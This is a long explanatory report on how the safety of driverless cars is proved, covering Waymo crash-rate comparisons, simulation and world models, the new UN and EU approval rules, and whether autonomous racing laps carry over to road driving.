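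The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has done its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took the crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

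The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this figure and the institute's cover different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. The choice of benchmark can therefore affect the comparison as much as the number of robotaxi crashes does.

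Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes per mile with the first rate would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

#### Deaths are still out of reach

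At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. That mileage alone does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a run without a single death. Waymo's published comparison does not separate fatal crashes from those with serious injuries, and the company says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis that drive mostly on city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Quartz (2026) reports similar caution from analysts, who note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The five cities also get little snow.

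Empty cars may also bias the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. Since crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries, empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

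A harder objection is that the fleet's driving software keeps changing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that each software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. Changes in the roads and traffic can do the same. If an update reset the count every week, each version would drive about four million miles. At Waymo's current crash rates, it would have two or three injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 15 for human drivers, which is enough to see a difference. For deaths, however, four million miles is roughly a seventieth of the distance the formula requires.

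Restarting the safety record after every software update is too strict, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Waymo pools data from all its versions, as researchers do when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. But it decides whether a new version is fit to release by using a set of evaluations carried out beforehand, rather than this pooled record. The company with the longest driverless record on public roads therefore uses that record to check its other methods, much as Kalra proposed in 2016.

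### Are track miles worth more than road miles?

Supporters of racing can answer that hard situations come up more often on a track than on public roads. Gan and Labi suggest that racing may offer "a more concentrated and potentially cost-effective validation environment" than other test sites. If they are right, treating a track mile as equal to a road mile undervalues racing as a test.

The argument is sound in principle, and it is possible to work out how much a track mile is worth. Let $f_i$ again be the number of times that situation $i$ occurs in a million kilometres of road driving, and $g_i$ the number for the same distance on a track. For testing that one situation, each kilometre on the track is worth

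$$m_i = \frac{g_i}{f_i}$$

kilometres on the road. Keep the earlier invented figure of one swerve at the handling limit in a million kilometres on the road, and suppose that a race car has to make one every ten kilometres. Then $m_i$ is 100,000, and the 317 km of clean racing at Yas Marina are worth about 32 million kilometres of road driving. That is a huge gain, although about 32 successful swerves still leave open a failure rate of up to one in eleven.

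However, the calculation needs $f_i$, which racing cannot provide, because the rules of the series and the behaviour of the other teams determine how often something happens on a track. If road cars in fact have to swerve like this once in 100,000 kilometres, the same laps are worth only 3.2 million kilometres. For a situation that never occurs on the track, such as a child crossing between parked cars, $g_i$ is zero, so every lap is worth zero kilometres. The method also assumes that a car which swerves correctly on a circuit would do so on a street.

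Road records can help show how much each kind of crash contributes to injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury over 271.3 million miles in its five areas. Of these, about 404 would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections, and another 158 would have involved pedestrians or cyclists. Only 72, or about 7%, would have been single-vehicle crashes, the group that includes most cases of a driver simply losing control. Better handling could prevent some of the other crashes too, and single-vehicle crashes probably make up a larger share on fast country roads. But on city streets, most injury crashes happen between vehicles at intersections or involve pedestrians or cyclists, and a racetrack has none of these.

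A racing team could use weights like these to estimate how much evidence of road safety its laps provide. Its argument would then depend on data that others had collected on public roads, and would apply only to the situations that the track contains.

### Testing on the public

The obvious objection to counting crashes on public roads is that the crashes have to happen there. The 3 in the rule of thumb is roughly the number of deaths average drivers would be involved in over 275 million miles. A fleet no better than they are would be expected to have three deaths during the test, and one ten times worse would have thirty if nobody stopped it. In practice a company or regulator would stop the worse fleet sooner, but only after someone had died, which would happen after about nine million miles on average.

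Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to take the risk, and it may not fall on them evenly. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department took place in the Tenderloin, a poor district with a serious drug problem. Two of the worst accidents involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, happened at the district's edge. In one, a car collided with a fire engine, and in the other, a car dragged a pedestrian. A fleet could lower the city's average crash rate and still increase the risk to people in the Tenderloin. Koopman's count does not show that this has happened, because it doesn't include the share of the robotaxis' driving that took place there.

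The usual reply is that human drivers also endanger the public, and that delaying driverless cars harms people too. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for releasing a car already known to be slightly safer, but it can't justify the first few million miles, when nobody yet knows whether the car is safer. For those miles, a developer has to rely on evidence from somewhere else.

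The exposure is also hard to defend if outsiders never learn the result. US rules require companies to report robotaxi crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In the reports for 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi developer, that were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Without the mileage, they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

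## The case for simulation first, and how regulators combine the methods

A developer that wants evidence before its cars meet the public can get most of it from simulation. When Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator in February, it put its driverless mileage at nearly 200 million and its simulated mileage in the billions. A simulated crash injures nobody and leaves no car to repair. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024), from a US non-profit that advises the government, adds that simulation can cheaply cover a multitude of scenarios, including some too risky or complicated to stage, and can run them faster than real time. (An ADS, or automated driving system, is the regulators' term for a system that does all the driving.)

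Supporters of simulation still want some real tests. In *Certification of AVs*, Balcombe (2020) proposed running most scenarios in simulation and repeating a small subset on a track to check the simulated results.

The number of tests matters because any situation has a great many versions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a scenario described in words, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, from one with a range for each parameter and one with exact values. If the pedestrian scenario has five parameters, such as the car's speed and the wetness of the road, and engineers want to try ten values of each, there are $10^5$, or 100,000, exact scenarios. At ten minutes each, running them all once on a proving ground would take almost two years, day and night. A thousand computers,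 each taking a minute per run, would finish in 100 minutes. Most runs would be uneventful, so many of the 32 studies in the survey use search programs, which choose each new run based on earlier results to find crashes sooner.

Simulation also lets engineers change one thing at a time. When Indiana's race car sped up at Indianapolis, its tyres were changing too. A simulator can hold the tyres constant and raise only the speed, though the result is only as accurate as its tyre model.

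Simulated miles can't go straight into the formula for miles without a death, because the developer decides what happens in them. Regulators would learn almost nothing about safety in a city from a billion simulated miles of empty motorway, but they might learn a great deal from a few thousand miles of near misses.

### How a recorded drive becomes a test

A test car records its sensor readings, its own movements and its estimates of where everyone else was. The simplest way to reuse a recording is to feed it to a new version of the software and see what the software would have done. This works as long as the new version makes the same choices as the old one. If the car braked for a cyclist in the original drive but the new version swerves left, the software needs camera images from a position where the car never was. The recorded cyclist also still moves as though the car had braked. Zhong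 and colleagues warn that simulations made from datasets quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path.

Engineers can do more with the recording by using it to build a three-dimensional copy of the scene, which a computer can draw from a new viewpoint. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, coloured blobs. But the copy contains only what the car's sensors picked up. According to Waymo, the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original. A realistic test also needs a model of how other road users would respond to the car's new behaviour.

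Once the scene can respond, engineers can turn a single near miss into many tests. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The car covers 6 metres in the half-second the software takes to react and another 12 while braking at 6 m/s², so it stops 2 metres short. If engineers move the pedestrian 4 metres closer and change nothing else, the car hits them at about 18 km/h. If they then cut the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the car stops in 15.6 metres, just short of the pedestrian. No responsible tester would try this with a person, and running these tests with a dummy on a proving ground would take a long time.

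Replay can also show when a car was too cautious. Waymo gives the example of checking whether a car that gave way could safely have driven more confidently. Supporters of racing say that competition penalises excessive caution, but a robotaxi developer can look for the same fault in recordings from the junctions where its own cars hesitate.

### Simulators that generate the scene

The Waymo World Model, a simulator Waymo announced in February, generates camera images and lidar readings as the simulated car moves, so it can continue a scene well beyond the point where a reconstruction runs out of data. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated images as the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way.

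Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to also produce lidar readings like those from Waymo's own sensors. Most developers train their simulators only on what their own cars have recorded. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wider range of videos, Waymo's engineers can create scenes that its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, or an elephant in the road.

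They can control these scenes by changing how the car drives, by rearranging the road, signals and other road users, or by typing a request, such as for snow or night. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, including lidar, of how the scene would have appeared to Waymo's sensors. Waymo considers this the most realistic option, because it starts from real footage.

This partly answers Koopman's argument about surprises that no test designer would think of. A model trained on vast amounts of video has learned from many odd events that are missing from any developer's list. But engineers who prompt it for a specific event, such as an encounter with an elephant, still have to think of that event first. If the model invents scenes by itself, nobody knows how often each would occur on a real road, so the results would not give a crash rate.

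Accuracy is a harder problem. Waymo's post includes many videos but no measurements of how closely the generated lidar readings match real ones. Waymo could make that comparison for rain or fog using its own recordings, but not for an animal its cars have never encountered. A learned simulator is therefore often hardest to check in the scenes where it is most useful.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each method

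Regulators have concluded that no single kind of test is enough. The UN's New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) combines several, which its drafters call pillars. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, lists auditing, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. Siemens, which sells simulation software, says in its account of NATM that virtual tests can build confidence in a whole system or a component and find difficult scenarios to try on a track or road.

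*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) rated the main methods against one another. The table summarizes the comparison.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Full control, exact repetition, wide variety, high efficiency | Very low fidelity; road users don't behave like real ones |
| Real vehicle with simulated surroundings | Higher fidelity than pure simulation | More complex and less efficient; still no real behaviour |
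| Closed track | High fidelity, with good control and repetition | Little variety; inefficient; easy to tune a car for; no real behaviour |
| Public road | Real behaviour; hard to tune a car for | Testers can't control or repeat what happens; dangerous situations are rare |

The ratings are consistent with MITRE's view of simulation's advantages but much less favourable on its realism. They also include a weakness that such lists often omit, that a manufacturer can tune its software to a test it knows in advance. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues point out that this can happen with any method but is particularly easy on closed tracks, where the scenarios vary little and repeat exactly. A racing team that has mapped the circuit to the centimetre has tuned its software in this way, which is legitimate because the aim is to win on that circuit.

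Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues disagree with the UN's approach mainly about how well the methods fill one another's gaps. Public roads show how people really behave, but mostly in ordinary situations, while simulators and tracks can recreate dangerous situations, but with scripted road users. They conclude that no current method can test a dangerous or very rare situation with people behaving as they really would. This matters most for software that predicts what others will do. In their own tests at a proving ground near Paris, a dummy pedestrian could turn its head towards the car before crossing, which gave the software a cue. The dummy cyclist did nothing unexpected, so the software had nothing to predict, and the car detected it from 100 metres away and kept a safe distance.

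Rivals in a race do choose their own moves, but they are race cars driven by other teams' software. Racing against them shows how well a system predicts racing software, but doesn't show how well it predicts a cyclist.

Like other staged tests, simulation is poor at revealing hazards that nobody anticipated. Guidance from the University of York says simulation is less suited to arguing that a system can cope with unknown hazards, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. It also says developers must validate a simulator before using its results to justify less real-world testing.

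### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) but has members worldwide. The forum adopted NATM's main document as a reference in June 2021, according to UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)* (2021), and later issued more detailed guidelines. These documents were recommendations, but in 2024 drafters began turning the advice on simulation into binding provisions.

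On 24 June 2026, the forum approved the same set of rules under two treaties with different members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a 1958 agreement with 62 parties allows a car produced in one participating country to be sold in the others without further checks, but a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China provides no such recognition.

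As of early December 2026, neither vote had changed what a manufacturer must do. The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a period of roughly one month, which conflicts with the formal notice.) The version for the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation 26, which each country has to bring into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do this only has to give the reason in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In March 2027, UNECE's members may adopt a guide to interpreting both texts.

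Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human and poses no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. It must also run a safety management system, a documented set of procedures for keeping the cars safe from design to retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that internal and external auditors must check the safety management system periodically. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report how they perform, and each car must record safety data.

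The rules set no fixed number of miles or standard list of manoeuvres. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

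According to the paragraphs of R185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios and set targets for how much of the operational design domain (ODD) they cover. The scenarios must include normal driving, situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults in the system. Assessors then judge whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the claims in the safety case. Foretellix takes this to mean that one kind of test can make up for a gap in another, provided the manufacturer documents how.

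Miles driven can count as evidence under the regulation, although Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, says they do not. None of the paragraphs it quotes excludes them. Road tests are one of the pillars, and the manufacturer must keep reporting its cars' record after approval. But submitting a large mileage without saying which situations it included would make for a weak submission.

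### The EU, China and the United States

The European Union has had its own law on approving driverless vehicles since 2022. It already has the structure of the new UN rules, with separate parts on traffic scenarios, audit, tests, the credibility of simulation and in-service reporting. A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a vehicle. The law sets a minimum list of scenarios, and the manufacturer must add others that suit the vehicle's ODD.

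The manufacturer also sets the safety target, subject to the authority's agreement. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law offers one death per ten million hours of operation as an example, but that a manufacturer may choose another measure if it can justify it. By the formula in the previous section, proving even the example target by driving would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night. A manufacturer that adopts such a target before going on sale therefore has to rely largely on other evidence, including simulation.

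UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method for checking whether driverless cars obey traffic law. The method has 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, and combines simulation, closed sites and public roads. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a Chinese representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that China's national regulation built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Detailed criteria make it easier to compare manufacturers, but they also give manufacturers more opportunity to tune their cars to the test.

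The US federal government was still working on voluntary guidance in late 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA opened a consultation on the topics in July and will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

The parts of the EU law and Regulation 185 that Foretellix quotes give no specific credit for racing. A manufacturer could in principle include race results in a safety case, since assessors consider all the tests it submits, but under Regulation 185 they also judge whether those tests are relevant. Laps of Yas Marina might support a claim about braking or swerving if the manufacturer could show that its road car used similar software and would respond similarly. Claims about traffic lights or pedestrian crossings would need other tests, such as those on a proving ground.

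### Can developers mark their own simulations?

The manufacturer writes most of the scenarios, builds or buys the simulator, runs the tests and proposes the pass mark. It could therefore pass its own tests by leaving out the scenarios its software handles badly, or by using a simulator in which pedestrians are easy to detect. Even without intending to cheat, engineers who tune software in a simulator for years may end up with software that relies on the simulator's errors.

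Regulators have responded by treating the simulator itself as something to test. Under the EU guidance, the manufacturer describes its simulation tools and how it manages them, verifies that they work as designed, and validates their results. Verification can catch a programming error in a tyre model, but validation is needed to show that the model behaves like a real tyre. The simulator therefore counts as credible only if its results agree with measurements from real cars, and many of those measurements have to be made on tracks.

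Assessors can also run their own tests. According to a European Commission proposal that UNECE published, they could base these confirmatory tests on the claims in the safety case and choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. The tests could be virtual, but only within the range the simulation tools can handle. Virtual tests save money, though an assessor who uses only the manufacturer's simulator would inherit any errors in it.

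Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, uses a more direct check. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2024), a draft of the protocol in use since January 2026, the manufacturer first shows that its simulation is good enough, and Euro NCAP then picks scenarios at random to repeat with a real car. If the simulation is wrong in a share $q$ of scenarios, the chance that $k$ random repeats will expose at least one error is

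$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Repeating ten randomly chosen scenarios has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong result if one scenario in ten is wrong, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred is. Random checks therefore discourage a manufacturer from submitting results that are too favourable across many scenarios, but they can easily miss a fault confined to a few situations.

rFpro, a company that makes simulators, says in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the UN regulation sets no particular threshold for simulator accuracy, probably because the quality of a simulation is so hard to express as a number. A standard from ISO, the international standards body, was at the final-draft stage in 2026. It gives procedures for assessing a virtual test environment as a whole, but not the individual models of sensors and vehicle dynamics inside it. For now, two authorities could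 disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a simulator is credible, which matters in a treaty that lets a car approved in one country be sold in the others.

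## Does driving at the limit of grip carry over to road cars?

The skill behind racing laps is mostly control at the limit of grip, and some of it should carry over to road cars because tyres obey the same physics on a circuit and on a motorway. But racing teams get much of their speed from knowing one circuit very well, and most drivers who crash on public roads make their mistake before the tyres start to slide. A carmaker that used racing laps in its safety case would therefore have to show that the skill also works in a road car.

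### One budget for braking and cornering

A tyre can push a car only so hard, whichever direction it pushes in. The limit is roughly the weight on the tyre multiplied by a coefficient of friction, $\mu$, which depends on the rubber and the road surface. For the whole car, this means that

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

where $a_x$ is the acceleration along the car (braking or speeding up), $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration in a corner, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². On a graph the limit is a circle, which engineers call the friction circle.

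An ordinary car on dry asphalt has enough grip for about 8 m/s² of braking and cornering combined. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it has $\sqrt{8^2-6^2}$, or about 5.3 m/s², left for cornering. If it brakes at the full 8 m/s², it has no grip left for steering. This formula treats the grip limit as a circle, which is only approximate, partly because braking shifts weight onto the front wheels, but the trade-off holds for every car.

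A race car has a larger budget because air flowing over its wings presses it onto the track without adding any mass. This downforce grows with the square of the speed, so the limit becomes

$$a_{\max} = \mu \, (g + k v^2)$$

where $k$ depends on the wings and the car's mass. On its fastest lap in the 2024 pre-qualification, TUM's car reached around 20 m/s² both in braking and in cornering, as Hoffmann and colleagues report. A road car has almost no downforce, so its limit stays much the same at any speed. Limits measured on a race car are therefore useless for a road car, even if the software that applies them is not.

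### Stopping from 250 km/h and from 110

A car that sees an obstacle travels some distance before its brakes act and some more while it slows down:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking. The race car in the earlier example, braking at 20 m/s² from 70 m/s, needs 122 metres to stop, plus 7 metres for every tenth of a second of delay. If a car were standing on the track 200 metres ahead, at the edge of TUM's tracking range, the software would have about 1.1 seconds to detect it and apply the brakes.

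Assuming a constant 20 m/s² overstates the race car's braking, because downforce fades as the car slows. If $\mu$ is 1.4 and the wings raise the limit to 20 m/s² at 70 m/s, the limit falls to 13.7 m/s² by the time the car stops, and the braking distance is about 147 metres. This ignores air resistance, which also helps to slow the car. The time to spare falls to about three-quarters of a second.

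A road car that only has to stop gains less from using the last few per cent of its grip than from reacting slightly sooner or slowing down beforehand. At 31 m/s (112 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop, plus 3.1 metres for each tenth of a second of delay before braking. With a delay of half a second, the total is about 76 metres. Braking 10% harder would save 5.5 metres, reacting two-tenths of a second sooner would save 6.2 metres, and arriving 10% slower would save 13 metres.

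### When swerving beats braking

Steering round an obstacle is a better case for racing skill. Suppose that a car has to move sideways by a distance $y$ and end up pointing straight ahead again. At best, it corners at the limit one way for half the manoeuvre and the other way for the rest, and travels

$$d = 2v\sqrt{\frac{y}{a}}$$

A car travelling at 31 m/s with a grip limit of 8 m/s² needs about 31 metres to move sideways by 2 metres, roughly half what it needs to stop. Swerving takes less distance than braking only at speeds above $4\sqrt{ay}$, where $a$ is the acceleration at the grip limit and $y$ is the sideways movement. In this example, that speed is 16 m/s (58 km/h). A real car needs more distance to swerve because sideways force takes time to build up, and it also needs an empty space to swerve into.

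Gan and Labi explain why ordinary driving software may do badly at the limit of grip. In gentle driving, a tyre's sideways force rises in proportion to its slip angle, the angle between where the wheel points and where it is going. Simple models assume it always does. Near the limit the force levels off, so a controller using such a model turns the wheels further but gets less sideways force than the model predicts. Racing software has to control the car in this range on every lap. This is probably the best technical argument that racing work carries over to road cars, and it applies mainly to fast roads.

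### How TUM's car stays close to the limit

TUM uses a grip map, a grid of multipliers that adjusts the planner's limits in each part of the track, because grip varies so much. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements from several racetracks in which it commonly varied by 50%. The multiplier $\theta$ scales separate limits for acceleration along the car and acceleration sideways. Before scaling, both limits depend on the car's speed and vertical acceleration, because a car presses harder on the road in a dip than over a crest. TUM can set $\theta$ lower away from the usual racing line, where the team has less data and debris collects, so that the car drives more cautiously when it leaves that line to overtake.

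The map reflects the controller's accuracy as well as the tyres' grip. In several corners the tyres could have provided more grip, but TUM's controller could not follow the planned path accurately enough, so the engineers kept $\theta$ low there until they had improved the controller. The multipliers are therefore specific to one circuit and one version of the software, and another team could not simply copy them into its own car.

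The software uses model predictive control to follow the planned trajectory. The controller uses a model of the car to predict the effect of different series of commands over the next few moments, and chooses a series that keeps the car near its trajectory without breaking any limit. It carries out only the start of that series, then measures where the car is and calculates again. The lower-level controllers correct for effects that the model leaves out.

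TUM made its car significantly faster with a small change to this controller, replacing a diamond-shaped grip limit with an octagonal one. The team had used a diamond, with its corners at full braking, full acceleration and full cornering in either direction, because straight-edged limits are easier to compute with than a circle. The diamond is accurate for pure braking or pure cornering but far too strict for a mixture. When a car brakes and corners equally hard, the circle allows 71% of the maximum for each, while the diamond allows only 50%. A regular octagon drawn inside the circle covers 90% of its area, compared with 64% for the diamond. A road car that has to brake and swerve at once would benefit from the same correction.

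Anti-lock braking and traction control work on the wheels directly. Both depend on slip, which for a braking wheel is

$$s = \frac{v - r\omega}{v}$$

where $r$ is the wheel's radius and $\omega$ its rate of rotation. Slip is zero when the wheel rolls freely and one when it locks. A tyre grips best at a small amount of slip and then loses grip, so TUM's program adjusts the brake pressure once slip passes a fixed threshold. It needs no model of the tyre, which makes it quick and easy to move to another car. However, road cars have had anti-lock brakes and traction control for decades. In this case TUM was putting road technology on a race car.

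### What depends on rehearsal

Model predictive control would work in a road car with a new model and new limits. But TUM's car also owed some of its speed to preparation for Yas Marina. The team calculated the racing line in advance. Where the car strayed from that line in the same way on every lap, the engineers moved the track edges in the software to compensate. They also capped the speed where quick shifts of weight between corners disturbed the controller. This kind of preparation doesn't help a car in a one-off emergency on a road nobody has prepared for.

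Hoffmann and colleagues write that their limits describe steady driving and leave out brief effects such as these weight shifts. That was good enough to come within 10% of a professional driver, but they expect the brief effects to matter more as the cars get faster. An emergency swerve consists almost entirely of such effects, so a car could lap a rehearsed circuit quickly and still be mediocre at swerving.

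A Formula Student experiment gives some idea of how a person and software compare without rehearsal. In *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a human driver and a driverless system each drove an unfamiliar track, in a race car the human had never driven. Their first laps took about the same time, and the human skidded after misjudging the grip. The human reached full pace by about the third lap, while the software improved gradually and was still roughly 3 seconds slower by its last lap. The comparison slightly favours the human, because the software followed the middle of the track and did not look for a faster line.

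Software that adapts as it drives should suit roads better than a grip map made by hand. Gan and Labi describe a controller by Kabzan and colleagues that compared its model's predictions with the car's actual behavior and learned to correct the errors. On a full-size Formula Student car, it cut lap times by about 10% compared with a standard controller. TUM also wants its car to build its own grip map, because making one by hand took so much work.

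A robotaxi fleet that drives the same streets every day could collect something like a grip map, but it would have to do so without sliding. Race cars reach the limit of grip at every corner, while a taxi carrying passengers seldom gets near it, so the taxi's data give little indication of where the limit is. Gan and Labi list several ways to estimate grip without reaching the limit, including cameras that recognise a slippery surface, microphones that pick up tyre noise, and careful measurement of the tiny slips in normal driving. Race teams study these methods too, though they need them less than taxi operators do.

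### Lap times against human drivers

Organisers often measure progress by comparing the software's lap times with a human's. The comparisons differ in what they test.

| Event | Software's best lap | Human's lap | Software compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina, full circuit, 2024 | 118.985 s (TUM) | Daniil Kvyat | Less than 10% slower |
| Modena, June 2025 | 58.3 s (Unimore) | 59.3 s, in a Lamborghini | 1.7% faster |
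| Yas Marina, short circuit, October 2025 | 58.87 s (Unimore) | 59.30 s, during data collection | 0.7% faster |
| Yas Marina, short circuit, November 2025 | 59.15 s (TUM) | 57.57 s (Kvyat) | 2.7% slower |

The November 2025 comparison is the most informative. Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver, and TUM's software drove the same type of car on the same evening. Wilde (2025), in *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*, reports that the software had a ten-second head start and Kvyat had ten laps to catch it. The driverless car finished just ahead of Kvyat's, but because of the head start, the finishing order doesn't show which was faster. A2RL (2025) explained afterwards that the aim was to compare fastest laps and that the head start kept the cars out of each other's way.

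A2RL says the lap-time gap between autonomous cars and a professional driver fell from about 10 seconds in 2024 to 1.58 seconds in 2025, and NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026) repeats the claim. But the 2024 lap took almost two minutes and the 2025 lap less than one. Ten seconds was about 9% of the human's time on the longer circuit, so as a share of lap time the gap shrank to a bit under a third of its former size, rather than to a sixth as it did in seconds, which is still fast progress for a year and a half.

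TUM's statements about the result differ. The university's press release, TUM (2025), says the software was "on a par with a professional racing driver", while the team's leader, Simon Sagmeister, said it still fell short of peak human performance. TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* gives the same car's best lap in the final, held shortly afterwards, as 58.1 seconds, about half a second slower than Kvyat's time.

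TUM MIRMI also calls the showcase lap fast enough to qualify for Formula 1. The team's head, Markus Lienkamp, explained in Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025) that a Formula 1 driver can qualify with a lap up to 7% slower than the best, which would be about four seconds. But that rule compares drivers with the fastest Formula 1 car, and Kvyat was driving a slower type of car. The comparison with Kvyat shows that the software drove its car well, but the lap might not have qualified for a grand prix.

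The human lap that the software beat in October was an easier target than the one Kvyat set a month later. According to A2RL (2025), in *Qualification for A2RL Season 2 Reaches Thrilling Conclusion*, a professional driver set the earlier lap, of 59.30 seconds, while gathering data. Kvyat's lap was 1.73 seconds faster than that and 1.3 seconds faster than Unimore's record. Awan (2025), in *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification*, quotes the organiser's chief executive, Stephane Timpano, as saying only that machines had beaten "some human benchmark times set during data collection".

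The Modena record is even weaker evidence of driving skill. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes it as the first time an autonomous vehicle had beaten a human's track record, but the software was driving a single-seater race car and the human had set the earlier record in a Lamborghini Huracán STO, a road-legal sports car. Most people would expect the race car to be faster whoever was driving.

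At Imola in 2026, the teams had nine days of testing. According to A2RL figures reported by NTU Singapore, the fastest autonomous test lap came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark set by Super Formula driver Juju Noda. Unimore's pole lap took 1:37.314, so the gap was probably a little under 1% of the lap time. As in October, the comparison depends on how hard the human was trying. The fastest race lap was 1:40, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, nearly three seconds slower than pole.

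雷峰网's *慕尼黑工大Johannes Betz 教授：时速300公里的自动驾驶超车*, a Chinese trade report of a June 2026 talk by Johannes Betz of TUM, says that TUM spent three years studying how racing drivers find the limit and used what it learned to build a system called APEX. Earlier software stuck to one ideal line, but APEX keeps adjusting its path using sensor data and memory. In tests with Mercedes-AMG, it beat a company test driver by 2.6 seconds and a former touring-car racer by 1 second, but was about 1.5 seconds a lap slower than the Formula 1 driver George Russell.

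These gaps can be roughly converted into stopping distances on a road. If two drivers follow the same line and one uses a constant fraction of the other's acceleration everywhere, lap time varies with one over the square root of that fraction. The 2.7% gap to Kvyat then corresponds to using about 95% of his acceleration. A road car that braked at 95% of its limit from 31 m/s would need about 63 metres to stop instead of 60. The 9% gap of 2024 corresponds to about 72 metres. Engine power also limits lap times, so the true figures would differ. By this estimate, the teams' progress between 2024 and 2025 would shorten an emergency stop by some 8 metres, which could easily save a life, and closing the rest of the gap to Kvyat would shorten it by only another 3.

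### What has reached road cars

Betz and colleagues compare the transfer of individual algorithms from autonomous racing to passenger cars with the influence of older motor sport, which they credit with inspiring disc brakes and turbochargers, both now found on production cars. Autonomous racing has far fewer such examples, and in their survey they found no sensors developed specifically for it.

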